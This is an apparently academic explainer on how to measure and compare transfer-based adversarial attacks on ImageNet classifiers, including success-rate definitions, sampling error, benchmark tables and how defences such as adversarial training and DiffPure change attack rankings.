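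The ratio is misleading when used to compare attacks instead of targets. OPS images from the same ResNet-50 fooled the ViT 9.0% of the time, hardly more often than PGD images did. But as a white-box attack on the ViT, OPS succeeded only 17.4% of the time, so its normalised rate is 0.52, more than twice PGD's. OPS scores higher mainly because its white-box success rate is low, and an attacker gains almost nothing by using it instead of PGD.

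### Which wrong label?

The targeted success rate replaces $f(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i$ in the basic formula with $f(x_i^{adv}) = y_i^*$, where $y_i^*$ is the target label. Clean error hardly affects this rate on ImageNet, because there are 999 wrong labels and a model that mislabels an unaltered image will rarely output the target one.

Targeted and untargeted rates can rank the same attacks differently. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, gave each image a random target class and counted both kinds of success on images that source and target had first got right. Their attacks train small classifiers to recognise what a class looks like in the source's intermediate layers, then push the image towards the chosen class. One version, FDA+ms, also pushes the image away from its original class. Another, FDA+fd, pushes its features as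 far as possible from where they started. They made the images on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and tried them on VGG-19 with a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Any wrong label | The chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack with momentum | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| FDA+ms | 91.9% | 21.7% |
| FDA+fd | 81.2% | 29.0% |

FDA+ms is the better choice for an attacker who wants any error, and FDA+fd for one who wants a specific error. The momentum attack made the model wrong about half the time but almost never caused the intended error.

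An untargeted success rate doesn't show which errors the model made. Ozbulak and colleagues found that models put many of their adversarial images in classes close in meaning to the correct one. Errors can also be concentrated in a single class. Zhao and colleagues report that models labelled almost all images from the CDTP attack, which they call CDA, as "harp". An operator could notice a sudden increase in "harp" labels, but CDTP's success rate of 99.2% on two undefended networks is similar to that of other strong attacks.

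### Why benchmarks discard so many images

Many researchers avoid the clean-error problem by using only images that every model in the experiment labels correctly before the attack. Every model then starts with zero error, so the basic rate equals the rate on images the target first got right, and all targets are tested on the same images. Li and colleagues chose their images this way, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues used 500 such images for most of their experiments.

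Choosing only images that are classified correctly removes the starting error only for the models used to choose them. Zhao and colleagues chose images that four undefended convolutional networks all got right, so three of their undefended columns start at zero error. They didn't use their defended models to choose the images, so the adversarially trained one starts at 22.2%. Anyone who adds a model to a benchmark later has to either choose the images again and rerun the old results, or accept a starting error above zero for the new model. Li and colleagues therefore report the accuracy of the target models instead of a success rate.

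Choosing which images to attack also changes what the rate measures. Ozbulak and colleagues started with the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and kept only those that seven models all labelled correctly, which left 19,025, or about 38%. These images are easier to classify than ordinary ones and probably harder to attack. Among them, attacks transferred more often when the model's second choice of label was close behind its first (the correlation was 0.58 for PGD). At least one of seven models is likely to misclassify an image like that, so the selection tends to remove it. If the remaining images are harder to attack, success rates on them understate how often the attacks would work on all the images that a single model classifies correctly.

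Images that pass selection can still be fragile. Random noise or a change in contrast, within a limit of 38 grey levels, altered at least one model's prediction for 9,615 of the 19,025 selected images. Attacks transferred much more often from these fragile images than from the rest. Two papers that use the same models and attacks can therefore report different success rates if one happens to sample more fragile images.

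### How much the choice of images matters

Test images are a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the images are a random draw, the reported rate will fall within

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

of it about 95% of the time. The margin is widest at 50%.

| Number of images | Margin at 50% | Margin at 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
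| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.8 points |

Testing five times as many images cuts the margin of error by slightly more than half. Zhao and colleagues used 100 images per attack on Google Cloud Vision, so their results have margins of up to ten points. The formula is rough for very low rates, but the uncertainty is still large relative to the rate. For example, the 1.4% for PGD against the ConvNeXt is seven images out of 500, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7% to 2.9%. The normalised rate has this uncertainty too, plus more from its denominator.

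Ozbulak and colleagues measured this effect by drawing 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, calculating how often attacks transferred between each pair of models, and repeating the process 10,000 times. The highest and lowest rates for a pair differed by as much as 12.5 points. For a rate near 50%, the formula predicts a gap of about 12 points between the two most extreme of 10,000 draws, so sampling error accounts for nearly all of the difference. Excluding the images with the closest and the most distant second choices cut the gap to 7.6 points, but the resulting rates describe a narrower set of images.

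Repeating an attack on the same images measures how much its success rate varies between runs, not how much it would vary with other images. Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks five times on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class. Sixteen attacks gave identical results every time because they involve no randomness. The other seven had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points, so rerunning the code gives nearly the same answer. But even an attack with no randomness and a success rate of 50% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three percentage points due to the choice of images.

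### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Suppose attack A fools a target on 500 of 1,000 images and attack B on 530. If each attack had its own random sample, the margin for the difference would be about 4.4 points, and a gap of 3 points would mean little. But researchers normally run both attacks on the same images, and an image that is easy for A is often easy for B. The images that both attacks fool, or that neither does, tell us nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. They might look like this:

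| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 490 | 10 |
| A fails | 40 | 460 |

The two attacks have different outcomes on 50 images, and B succeeds on 40 of them. If neither attack were better, which one succeeded on each of these images would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 40,000 tries. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, uses this reasoning. The margin of error for the difference is only 1.4 points.

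With the same success rates, the attacks might instead disagree on 430 images, with only A succeeding on 200 and only B on 230. A split like that could easily be due to chance, even though the margin is still 4.1 points. The two published rates are identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell which case occurred without the result for each image. Carlini and colleagues also advise comparing attacks image by image, because if a supposedly weaker attack succeeds on many images where a stronger one fails, the stronger one may not be working properly.

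The same test can compare an attack with no attack. DI's success rate against Zhao and colleagues' adversarially trained model was 22.9%, which is 0.7 points above the model's error rate with no attack, or about 35 more errors on 5,000 images. If DI made 40 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers correct, it had a small but real effect. If those counts were 400 and 365, chance could explain the difference.

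### Several attacks on one image

When researchers test a model against several attacks, they need some way to combine the results. This invented table has three attacks and five images, all of which the model labels correctly before the attack:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
| 2 | fooled | fooled | correct | fooled |
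| 3 | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 4 | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The average over the attacks is 33%, and the best single attack scores 40%. The per-image worst case, in the last column, is 80%. Writing $s_a(x_i) = 1$ if attack $a$ fools the model on image $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, the best single attack and the per-image worst case are

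$$\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_a(x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_a s_a(x_i)$$

Results from several attacks can be summarised by the success rate of the best single attack, or by the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the per-image version attack bundling and shows how much the two rates can differ. If there are $n$ images and $n$ attacks, and each attack fools the model on a different image, every attack has a success rate of $1/n$ (1% when $n = 100$), while the bundle succeeds on every image. The average over attacks is an even worse measure of a defence, because adding weak attacks lowers it, whereas adding attacks can never lower the per-image rate.

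A white-box attacker can run every attack on their own copy of the model and send whichever image works, so they can achieve the per-image worst case. Goodfellow points out that random restarts of a single attack are also a bundle, and AutoAttack's results are also scored by the per-image worst case. The bundle should include the unaltered image too, since the budget permits changing nothing. Clean errors then deliberately count as successes, so the rate can't fall below the clean error rate, as GAP's did.

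The per-image worst case overstates the success rate of a transfer attacker with one attempt, because they can't see which version fools the target. Goodfellow suggests that they choose, for each image, the version that fools the most models in their own collection. Bundling can also mislead if the defence is random, since a model whose answers vary may fail once on almost any image. In that case Goodfellow recommends trying each version several times and choosing the one that does best on average.

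## How should a table of source and target models be read?

Researchers usually publish transfer results as a grid, with attacks or source models along one side and target models along the other. Much of today's format goes back to a 2017 competition, described by Kurakin and colleagues, that Google Brain held for NIPS, a machine learning conference. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences as programs for the organisers to run. The organisers gave each program 500 seconds per batch of 100 images and drew each batch's budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They prepared 5,000 secret images for scoring and another 1,000 for teams to develop their entries on. Transfer researchers still test on those 1,000, often under the name "ImageNet-compatible dataset", and 16/255 is still the most common budget.

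### The 2017 results

The organisers ranked attacks by average success rate, but they also computed a worst case for each attack, its success rate against the defence that resisted it best. The winning attack, from the team TSAIL, averaged 78.2% but had a worst case of only 13.6%. The runner-up, from the team Sangxia, averaged 77.7% and had a worst case of 34.1%. An attacker who doesn't know which defence to expect would probably prefer the runner-up.

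The defences show the same pattern. TSAIL also won the defence track, labelling 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack most effective against it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked 24th. The averages also include targeted attacks, which the organisers found much weaker than untargeted ones, so a high average partly reflects weak attacks.

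Sangxia's team ran a separate test, laid out much like a modern transfer table. They built adversarial images on an ensemble of seven networks with a budget of 16/255, then tested them on members of the ensemble and on three held-out networks. They used 18,000 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3, a convolutional network, labelled correctly.

| Target | Part of the ensemble? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
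| Inception v3 | yes | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 92.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | yes | 92.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | yes | 87.4% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | yes | 83.7% |
| Inception v4 | no | 91.7% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (two versions) | no | 62.8% and 58.1% |

Only the last two rows measure transfer. The undefended Inception v4 was barely harder to fool than the networks in the ensemble, but it is closely related to two of them. The two held-out adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool than the adversarially trained ones in the ensemble, so an average over all eight targets would have overstated how well the attack transfers to defended models.

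### White-box cells and transfer cells

Another entrant, whose defence came fourth, published a small grid with several sources. Its columns are sources and its rows are targets, the reverse of the layout in many other papers. The attacks had a budget of 16/255.

| Target | Made on Inception v3 | Made on seven undefended networks | Made on four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100% (source) | 100% (source) | 26.3% |
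| Inception v4 | 42.5% | 80.6% | 21.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 20.6% | 41.3% | 100% (source) |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 10.6% | 23.8% | 94.4% (source) |

A cell reports a white-box attack when its target is also a source. If every source is a single model and the rows and columns follow the same order, these cells form the diagonal. An ensemble has a white-box cell for every member, so a grid of ensembles has many more. Inception v4 is in none of the ensembles, so its row has no white-box cells and its results can be compared directly. Using seven sources instead of one nearly doubled the success rate against it. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests that the author used 160 images, so a difference of a few points between two cells means little.

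Some cells lie between the two types. The defence that came second in the competition put random resizing and padding in front of a publicly available adversarially trained network. TSAIL's winning attack had the same network in its ensemble. The attackers didn't know about the resizing, but they had the classifier's parameters, which is much more than a true transfer attacker has. This kind of overlap may not be clear from the target's name in a column heading, so readers need to check what a defended target consists of.

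### Why the grid is not symmetric

Adversarial images made on model A may fool model B more often than images made on B fool A. The cosine between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. The target's sensitivity and the source's smoothness can both change when the models swap roles, so they may explain it.

Li and colleagues give an example from TA-Bench, their 2023 benchmark. They ran SGM, combined with several input transformations and momentum, from a ResNet-50 and from a ViT with a budget of 8/255. The success rates below are 100% minus the accuracies they report:

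| Target | Made on ResNet-50 | Made on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | source | 70.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| Inception v3 | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| ViT | 51.7% | source |
| DeiT | 52.4% | 71.2% |
| BEiT | 63.2% | 84.4% |
| Swin | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Average of the nine other models | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Average of the eight shared targets | 70.1% | 71.4% |

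Images made to attack the ViT fooled the ResNet-50 70.0% of the time, and images made to attack the ResNet-50 fooled the ViT 51.7% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that attacks seem to pass more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. But the comparison changes both the source and the target, so the ResNet-50 might be a poor source or the ViT might be a hard target.

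Comparing two sources on the same target, by reading across a row, avoids the problem. Each source was the better one for networks resembling itself. The ResNet-50 was better for all four of the other convolutional networks, by 5 to 28 points. The ViT was better for the other three transformers and for MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches with fully connected layers, by 13 to 24 points.

The ViT's average success rate as a source over nine target models is 3.2 points higher than the ResNet-50's. But the two averages cover different targets, because each source is left out of its own average. The ResNet-50's average includes the ViT, which is a fairly hard target for it, while the ViT's average includes the ResNet-50 instead. On the eight targets that both averages include, the ViT's lead shrinks to 1.3 points.

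### What goes into an "average" column

The benchmark from Wang, Ge and colleagues fixes the source for most of its tables and puts an attack in each row. Its 13 columns are the ResNet-50 source itself, seven other undefended networks (three convolutional and four that the paper counts as transformers) and five defences. A last column headed "Average" takes the mean of all 13. Splitting that average into its parts changes how some attacks compare:

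| Attack | Published average | ResNet-50 source | Seven unseen undefended models | Five defences | Lowest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 14.5% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 99.0% | 84.5% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 60.5% | 59.8% |

In the published column of averages, adding momentum to I-FGSM raises the success rate from 27.7% to 38.3%, or 10.6 points. On the seven undefended models that the attacker hasn't seen, it raises the rate from 19.6% to 34.3%, or 14.7 points. The white-box success rate is nearly 100% for both attacks, so it adds about 7.7 points to each average and nothing to the difference. The defence columns also lower the average gain. On the adversarially trained model, which is one of them, both attacks have a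 success rate of about 40%, nearly all of which seems to be the model's error on clean images.

Including the white-box cell in an average can also hide a difference between attacks. I-FGSM's published average is only slightly below FGSM's, at 27.7% against 30.3%, because I-FGSM succeeds twice as often on the source model. On the seven unseen undefended models, it trails FGSM by 8.9 points.

An average can even reverse the order of two attacks. BSR, which cuts the image into blocks and shuffles and rotates them, is slightly behind DeCoWA in the published average, but it is 2.7 points ahead on the unseen undefended models and 6.2 points behind on the five defences. A researcher who cares about ordinary classifiers would therefore choose BSR over DeCoWA, but DeCoWA is better against these defences. DeCoWA is also better if the attack must work on the ViT, the hardest of the undefended models,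 where it succeeds 59.8% of the time and BSR 54.3%.

Even among the seven unseen undefended models, the success rate depends on the type of model. I-FGSM fooled the three convolutional networks 29.3% of the time on average and the four transformers 12.3%. The same attack would have scored much higher on a benchmark with six convolutional networks and one transformer, so the mix of target models is worth checking before comparing averages from two papers.

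Ensemble attacks distort the average column further. Wang, Ge and colleagues' ensemble attacks use four convolutional networks as sources, so four of the 13 cells are white-box. The basic ensemble attack averages 66.8%, and about 31 points of that come from these four cells. GAA, which uses only the ResNet-50 as a source and combines gradients from points near the current image, averages 66.6%. On the four transformers, which neither attack used as a source, GAA succeeded 60.1% of the time and the ensemble attack 54.4%, though their averages are nearly equal.

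The source can also change partway down a table. In the benchmark's table of attacks that alter the source model, some rows start from the ResNet-50 and others from the ViT. SGM was run from the ResNet-50, so its 100% in the ResNet-50 column is a white-box result. TGR, which adjusts gradients inside a transformer, was run from the ViT, so its 57.9% in the same column is a transfer result. A few attacks, including MTA, train their own source model, so MTA's 68.7% in that column isn't a white-box result.

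### Averaging over sources

A benchmark with one source can't show whether an attack works only from that source. Li and colleagues therefore use each of their ten undefended models as a source in turn and attack the other nine. If $a_{st}$ is the accuracy of target $t$ on images made on source $s$, the average accuracy for a source is

$$\text{AA}_s = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t \ne s} a_{st}$$

The sum leaves out the source itself, so no white-box cell enters it. They then summarise the ten values in three ways:

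$$\text{AAA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_s \text{AA}_s, \qquad \text{WAA} = \max_s \text{AA}_s, \qquad \text{BAA} = \min_s \text{AA}_s$$

AAA is the average accuracy over sources. WAA is the highest accuracy, which is the worst result for the attacker, and BAA is the lowest. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack on all three measures. The table gives the accuracy remaining after I-FGSM and after the benchmark's strongest combination of input transformations and momentum, both with a budget of 8/255. The last column gives results for the combined attack on 15 more targets, including larger and newer networks.

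| Source | I-FGSM | Combined attack | Combined attack, 15 further targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 35.7% | 52.4% |
| VGG-19 | 91.2% | 48.3% | 57.1% |
| Inception v3 | 93.7% | 58.6% | 69.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 95.5% | 53.0% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 88.3% | 33.6% | 42.5% |
| ViT | 90.3% | 32.7% | 42.1% |
| DeiT | 90.3% | 36.6% | 48.9% |
| BEiT | 89.6% | 33.7% | 42.3% |
| Swin | 94.8% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
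| MLP-Mixer | 94.4% | 46.6% | 67.4% |
| Average (AAA) | 91.6% | 42.4% | 52.7% |
| Best for the attacker (BAA) | 87.8% | 32.7% | 42.1% |
| Worst for the attacker (WAA) | 95.5% | 58.6% | 69.7% |

The same combined attack leaves the targets 32.7% accurate when it uses one source model and 58.6% accurate when it uses another. BAA applies to an attacker who can test every source locally and knows which transfers best. WAA applies to one who happened to pick the least suitable source. A benchmark with a single source provides neither number.

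The table supports a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are generally better sources than traditional convolutional networks. With plain I-FGSM, the ResNet-50 was the best source. With the combined attack, the ViT and BEiT beat it by two or three points on the original targets, while DeiT was about a point worse and Swin almost ten points worse. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some design ideas from transformers, was as good as the best transformers. The case for transformers is stronger on the 15 further targets, where all four did better than the ResNet-50, the ViT by ten points.

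The source model's training matters as well as its architecture. ViT, DeiT and BEiT share one architecture but were trained differently. Li and colleagues also used each as the source for SE, an attack that treats the successive blocks of a transformer as an ensemble. The targets' average accuracy under attack was 35.9% with ViT as the source, 24.7% with BEiT and 18.6% with DeiT. The DeiT result was the lowest average in their main comparison, followed closely by 18.8% for LinBP, which alters backpropagation through the source, with ConvNeXt.

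The ranking of attacks also depends on the source. NAA and FIA both attack intermediate features but use different methods to decide which ones are important. When each was combined with I-FGSM, FIA did better from the two older networks, ResNet-50 (where it lowered accuracy to 68.5%, against 70.3% for NAA) and VGG-19. NAA did better from each of the other eight sources, by as much as 16 points from ConvNeXt. A test using only the two older networks would have wrongly suggested that FIA was the better attack for the others.

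The choice of targets can also mislead. Li and colleagues trained generator attacks on a ResNet-152, a deeper relative of the ResNet-50. The best of them, GAPF (called LTP by Wang, Ge and colleagues), fooled VGG-19 93.8% of the time and the ResNet-50 92.8%, but the ViT only 14.2%. The combined attack from the same ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 92.9% of the time and the ViT 50.5%. In a table with only older convolutional targets, the two attacks would look about equally strong.

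### Choosing sources

The computation needed for a full grid grows quickly as models are added. Ten models require 100 cells for each attack, and 48 require 2,304. Someone testing a single system needs only one column, but still has to choose the source models.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing source models by their similarity to the target, measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester feeds the same inputs to both networks, records how alike each network's internal responses are for every pair of inputs, and compares the two patterns to get a score from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so Cox and Bunzel suggest at least one source above about 0.55 and at least one below about 0.35. They recommend more than two sources in total, preferably five or more.

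Cox and Bunzel reason that similar networks tend to share adversarial examples, so several similar sources may only expose the same weaknesses, while a dissimilar source might expose others. They argue that testing every possible source is infeasible and that a varied sample is the best substitute. They report no experiments showing that a mixed set yields more successful attacks than the same number of similar or randomly chosen sources. Their thresholds come from convolutional networks, and they advise adjusting the thresholds to the application.

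A source's similarity to the target may be a poor guide to how well its attacks transfer when an attacker can modify the source. Zhao and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121 using a plain ResNet-50 and several altered versions as sources, and measured how far each source's outputs differed from the target's. Images from the plain ResNet-50 fooled the target 79.6% of the time. IAA, which smooths the network and rescales its residual blocks to make attacks transfer, raised this to 99.5%. Its altered source differed most from the target, with a divergence of 22.4 against 14.8 for the plain network, and labelled only 34.9% of the test images correctly. This divergence compares outputs, whereas CKA compares internal responses, and the comparison covered only one target. But a tester who chose sources by accuracy or output similarity would have missed the most effective one.

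The choice of sources has also biased comparisons between ensemble attacks. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that optimise an image on several sources and then refine it with a few queries to the target. Of the eight methods it lists, some use three sources and one uses 20, so a stronger result may come from the larger ensemble. Its 16 scenarios cover two datasets, sources that resemble one another or differ, and ordinary or robust targets. It also includes simple baselines that average over the sources and never query the target.

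The published methods did worse than the baselines in every scenario. Brau and colleagues also found that querying the target added little or nothing, contrary to earlier papers, and that robust targets remained an open problem. So when an ensemble does well in a table, the reason may be the choice of source models rather than the method for combining them. A row for a plain average over the same sources would show whether the method helped.

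### From the grid to a system in use

The source and target models in these tables usually learned from the same ImageNet images and choose among the same thousand labels. These similarities may not hold between a source model and a deployed system. TA-Bench assumes that the attacker has either the target's training data or a model trained on it.

A deployed classifier also preprocesses images before classifying them. When Li and colleagues sent I-FGSM images made on the ResNet-50 straight to the targets, the average success rate was 13.8%. It fell to 12.2% when each target first resized and cropped the images as its developers intended. An attacker can't easily plan for this preprocessing without knowing the target's settings.

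Besides laboratory models, Zhao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose architecture and training data are not public. They sent it 100 images for each attack and counted any change in its top label as a success. The success rate was 55% for PGD and 94% for GAPF. It was between 80% and 88% for the other three untargeted generator attacks, and between 59% and 74% for most of the remaining attacks.

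The gap between PGD and GAPF is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences aren't reliable. DI beat PGD by 99.1% to 72.7% on VGG-19, but by only 65% to 55% on Google's service, a gap too small to trust with 100 images. So the column supports the conclusion that generator attacks did best on this service, but it is weak evidence for how the others rank.

The 55% for PGD is harder to interpret. It may mean that the service was easier to fool than Inception v3 (43.6%) or the ViT (21.2%), even though those models share the source's training data. Another explanation is that the service's top label is unstable. If two labels have nearly equal scores for a photograph, almost any change to it could swap them, much as random noise did with Ozbulak and colleagues' fragile images.

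To separate the two explanations, the tester could run a control, sending the same 100 photographs with harmless changes, such as random noise within the same budget or JPEG compression, and counting how often the top label changed. If it changed for 10 photographs, most of PGD's 55 successes would be due to the attack, but if it changed for 50, PGD would have done little more than the harmless changes. Zhao and colleagues' table of results has no such control, so we don't know how high the success rate on Google's service would be with harmless changes alone. GAPF's lead over PGD is still informative, because both attacks were tested on the same service under the same rule.

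Counting only the changes that matter to the service's users would also help. Changing a label from "dog" to "husky" does no damage, but removing every weapon-related label from a picture of a weapon might. Researchers could group the service's labels by meaning before the test and count only changes from one group to another.

Zhao and colleagues also mention a larger evaluation on commercial platforms, but it included only attacks published before 2017, such as FGSM. It therefore can't show whether the generator attacks that did best on Google's service would do as well on other companies' systems.

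## Why are success rates lower against advanced defences?

Attacks that fool nearly every undefended network can fail against a defended one. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, the LTP generator, with ResNet-50 as its source network, fooled seven other undefended networks 87.5% of the time on average. Its success rate against the adversarially trained model was 41.1%, and roughly 39 points of that appear to be errors the model makes without any attack. Some of the drop comes from the defence's effect on the perturbation, and the rest comes from the attacker's choice of source network. Researchers usually build attack images on undefended networks, whose weaknesses a defended target may not share.

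### Adversarial training

One of the adversarially trained networks that Zhao and colleagues tested was trained against 30-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Such training favours parameters for which no permitted change to the input raises the loss by much, which usually means small gradients.

In the linear estimate of transfer, the target's loss rises less if its gradient is small or points in a different direction from the source's. Adversarial training makes the gradient smaller and changes its direction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks cluster much more tightly around zero than those of ordinary networks. The pixels that affect the loss lie mostly on the object in the picture, while in ordinary networks they look like scattered noise. An attack built on an ordinary network therefore uses much of its perturbation budget on pixels that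 hardly affect the robust target.

Very different attacks get almost the same score against advanced defences. FD is an adversarially trained model with extra filtering blocks, and it mislabels 18.6% of unaltered images. Of the 25 attacks Zhao and colleagues tested against it, 24 had success rates between 18.2% and 22.6%. Only RFA, which uses an adversarially trained source model, did better, at 53.4%.

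The protection depends on the limit that developers set during training. Another of the models, AT2, was trained to resist changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 3.0. The attacks used a max-norm limit instead, and changing each of an image's 150,528 values by 16/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 24, eight times AT2's training limit. Every attack succeeded more than 61% of the time against AT2, which mislabels only 23% of unaltered images.

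A newer variant, PubDef, trains the model on adversarial examples made on 24 public networks, because a transfer attacker is likely to use such networks. It keeps 95.4% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 77.8% for the PGD-trained model described above. But PGD images still fooled it 48.7% of the time and DI images 85.5%. Both attacks had a budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 used in PubDef's original tests.

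### Simple filters

Bit-depth reduction, one kind of input preprocessing, rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With two bits per value, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the levels are 0, 85, 170 and 255. A value of 100 rounds to 85, and so does any value within 16 of it, so rounding erases a change of up to 16 at that pixel. But 120 also rounds to 85, while 136 rounds to 170, so rounding increases that change from 16 to 85. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, a change of 16 would cross a rounding boundary for about a fifth of them.

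Pixel deflection replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. Random resizing and padding, which DI uses in an attack, is used here as a defence, meant to disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact positions.

Filtering the input images did not help much. PGD images succeeded 100% of the time against bit-depth reduction and pixel deflection and 98.2% of the time against resizing and padding. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier tests in which such filters worked used much smaller perturbations and attackers who ignored the filter.

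### Trained purifiers

HGD and NRP, two of the purification defences that Zhao and colleagues tested, each use a network trained to clean adversarial images. HGD trains its network to minimise the difference between the cleaned image and the original in a classifier's intermediate features, so that the classifier responds to both in the same way. NRP trains its network on images that an attack has altered to disturb features, and minimises the difference in both pixels and features.

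DiffPure adds random noise to the incoming image, then uses a diffusion model to remove that noise along with much of the perturbation. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into natural pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure needs no adversarial examples for training.

Fine-grained perturbations should do worse against DiffPure than smooth ones because the noise it adds hides them more easily. If the noise has a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, it easily hides a change of 16 levels in one pixel. But if the attack shifts every pixel in a 16-by-16 block by 16 levels in the same direction, the average change over the block is still 16 levels, while the standard deviation of the averaged noise is only about 4. The diffusion model can then reconstruct the coarse pattern as part of the image.

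### Randomised smoothing

A smoothed classifier also uses noise, but it takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image instead of restoring it. The attack has to change the labels of enough copies to change the winning label. If 90 of 100 noisy copies get the right label, a perturbation that makes 30 of those 90 wrong still leaves a correct majority of 60.

In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, more than a dozen weak attacks had success rates of 26% to 28% against the smoothed model, which suggests that the model misclassifies about 26% of images without an attack. As with DiffPure, a smooth perturbation should survive the noise better than a fine-grained one.

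### Attack rankings change with the defence

Wang, Ge and colleagues' tables list DI and TI as DIM and TIM, and their TI is the version that blurs the gradient. DRA retrains the source model so that its gradient follows the distribution of natural images in each class. All the attacks in the table below used a budget of 16/255.

| Target | DI | TI | LTP | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unseen undefended networks, average | 50.9% | 31.1% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
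| Adversarially trained model | 41.4% | 41.7% | 41.1% | 70.8% |
| HGD | 42.0% | 25.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 28.8% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 85.7% |
| NRP | 58.3% | 56.6% | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure | 19.9% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 75.3% |

DI beat TI on each of the seven undefended networks, by almost 20 points on average, but TI beat DI by 12.4 points against DiffPure. TI's 3.7-point lead against smoothing is less certain, because the margin of error for two separate samples of 1,000 images would be about 4 points. Against the adversarially trained model, TI succeeded on three more images than DI.

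LTP and DRA were almost equally strong on the undefended networks. Against the smoothed model, LTP's success rate was 29.4%, little more than that of the weakest attacks, while DRA's was 85.7%. Testing only on undefended networks would have missed this difference.

Blurring plausibly explains TI's advantage, since it makes neighbouring pixels change together. PI-FGSM, an attack that spreads part of its perturbation to surrounding pixels, shows the same pattern. Its average success rate on the undefended networks was lower than variance tuning's (38.7% vs 54.6%), but it did better against DiffPure (38.3% vs 22.9%) and smoothing (35.0% vs 30.5%).

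Zhao and colleagues' version of TI helps test the blurring explanation because it shifts the image by up to two pixels and does not blur the gradient. DI and this version of TI each fooled DiffPure 16.1% of the time, so the shifting alone doesn't seem to help. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, such as whether the attacks use momentum, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

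### Do defences fit the attacks they were built with?

Zhao and colleagues explain reversals like these by comparing defences to overfitted models. In their view, a defence works well against the kind of perturbation used to build it and poorly against others. Their main example compares NRP with DiffPure:

| Attack | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean error) | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| PGD | 78.9% | 13.1% |
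| CDTP | 3.9% | 62.0% |
| RFA | 21.0% | 69.4% |
| GAP | 2.0% | 16.8% |

NRP stopped CDTP but let most PGD images through, and DiffPure did the reverse. CDTP's generator produces smooth, large-scale patterns, which resemble the feature-disturbing images NRP was trained on. PGD produces finer, noisier patterns, which are closer to the noise that DiffPure's diffusion model learned to remove.

CDTP's 3.9% success rate against NRP is lower than the defence's error rate on unaltered images. The classifier was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, possibly because NRP also "corrects" images that have no perturbation and damages some of them.

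The rest of their results only partly support the explanation. Four attacks had success rates above 35% against DiffPure, and all four were below 37% against NRP, which is the expected trade-off. But two other generators, GAP and BIA, succeeded 2.0% and 2.6% of the time against NRP and only 16.8% and 20.0% against DiffPure, so a perturbation that NRP removes easily isn't necessarily hard for DiffPure to remove. MI-FGSM and PI, both momentum attacks, belong to the same family and should have similar patterns, but their success rates against NRP were 49.4% and 93.3%.

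The contrast between the two defences is also much weaker in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark than in Zhao and colleagues'. Both used a budget of 16/255, and their attacks, I-FGSM and PGD respectively, are nearly identical.

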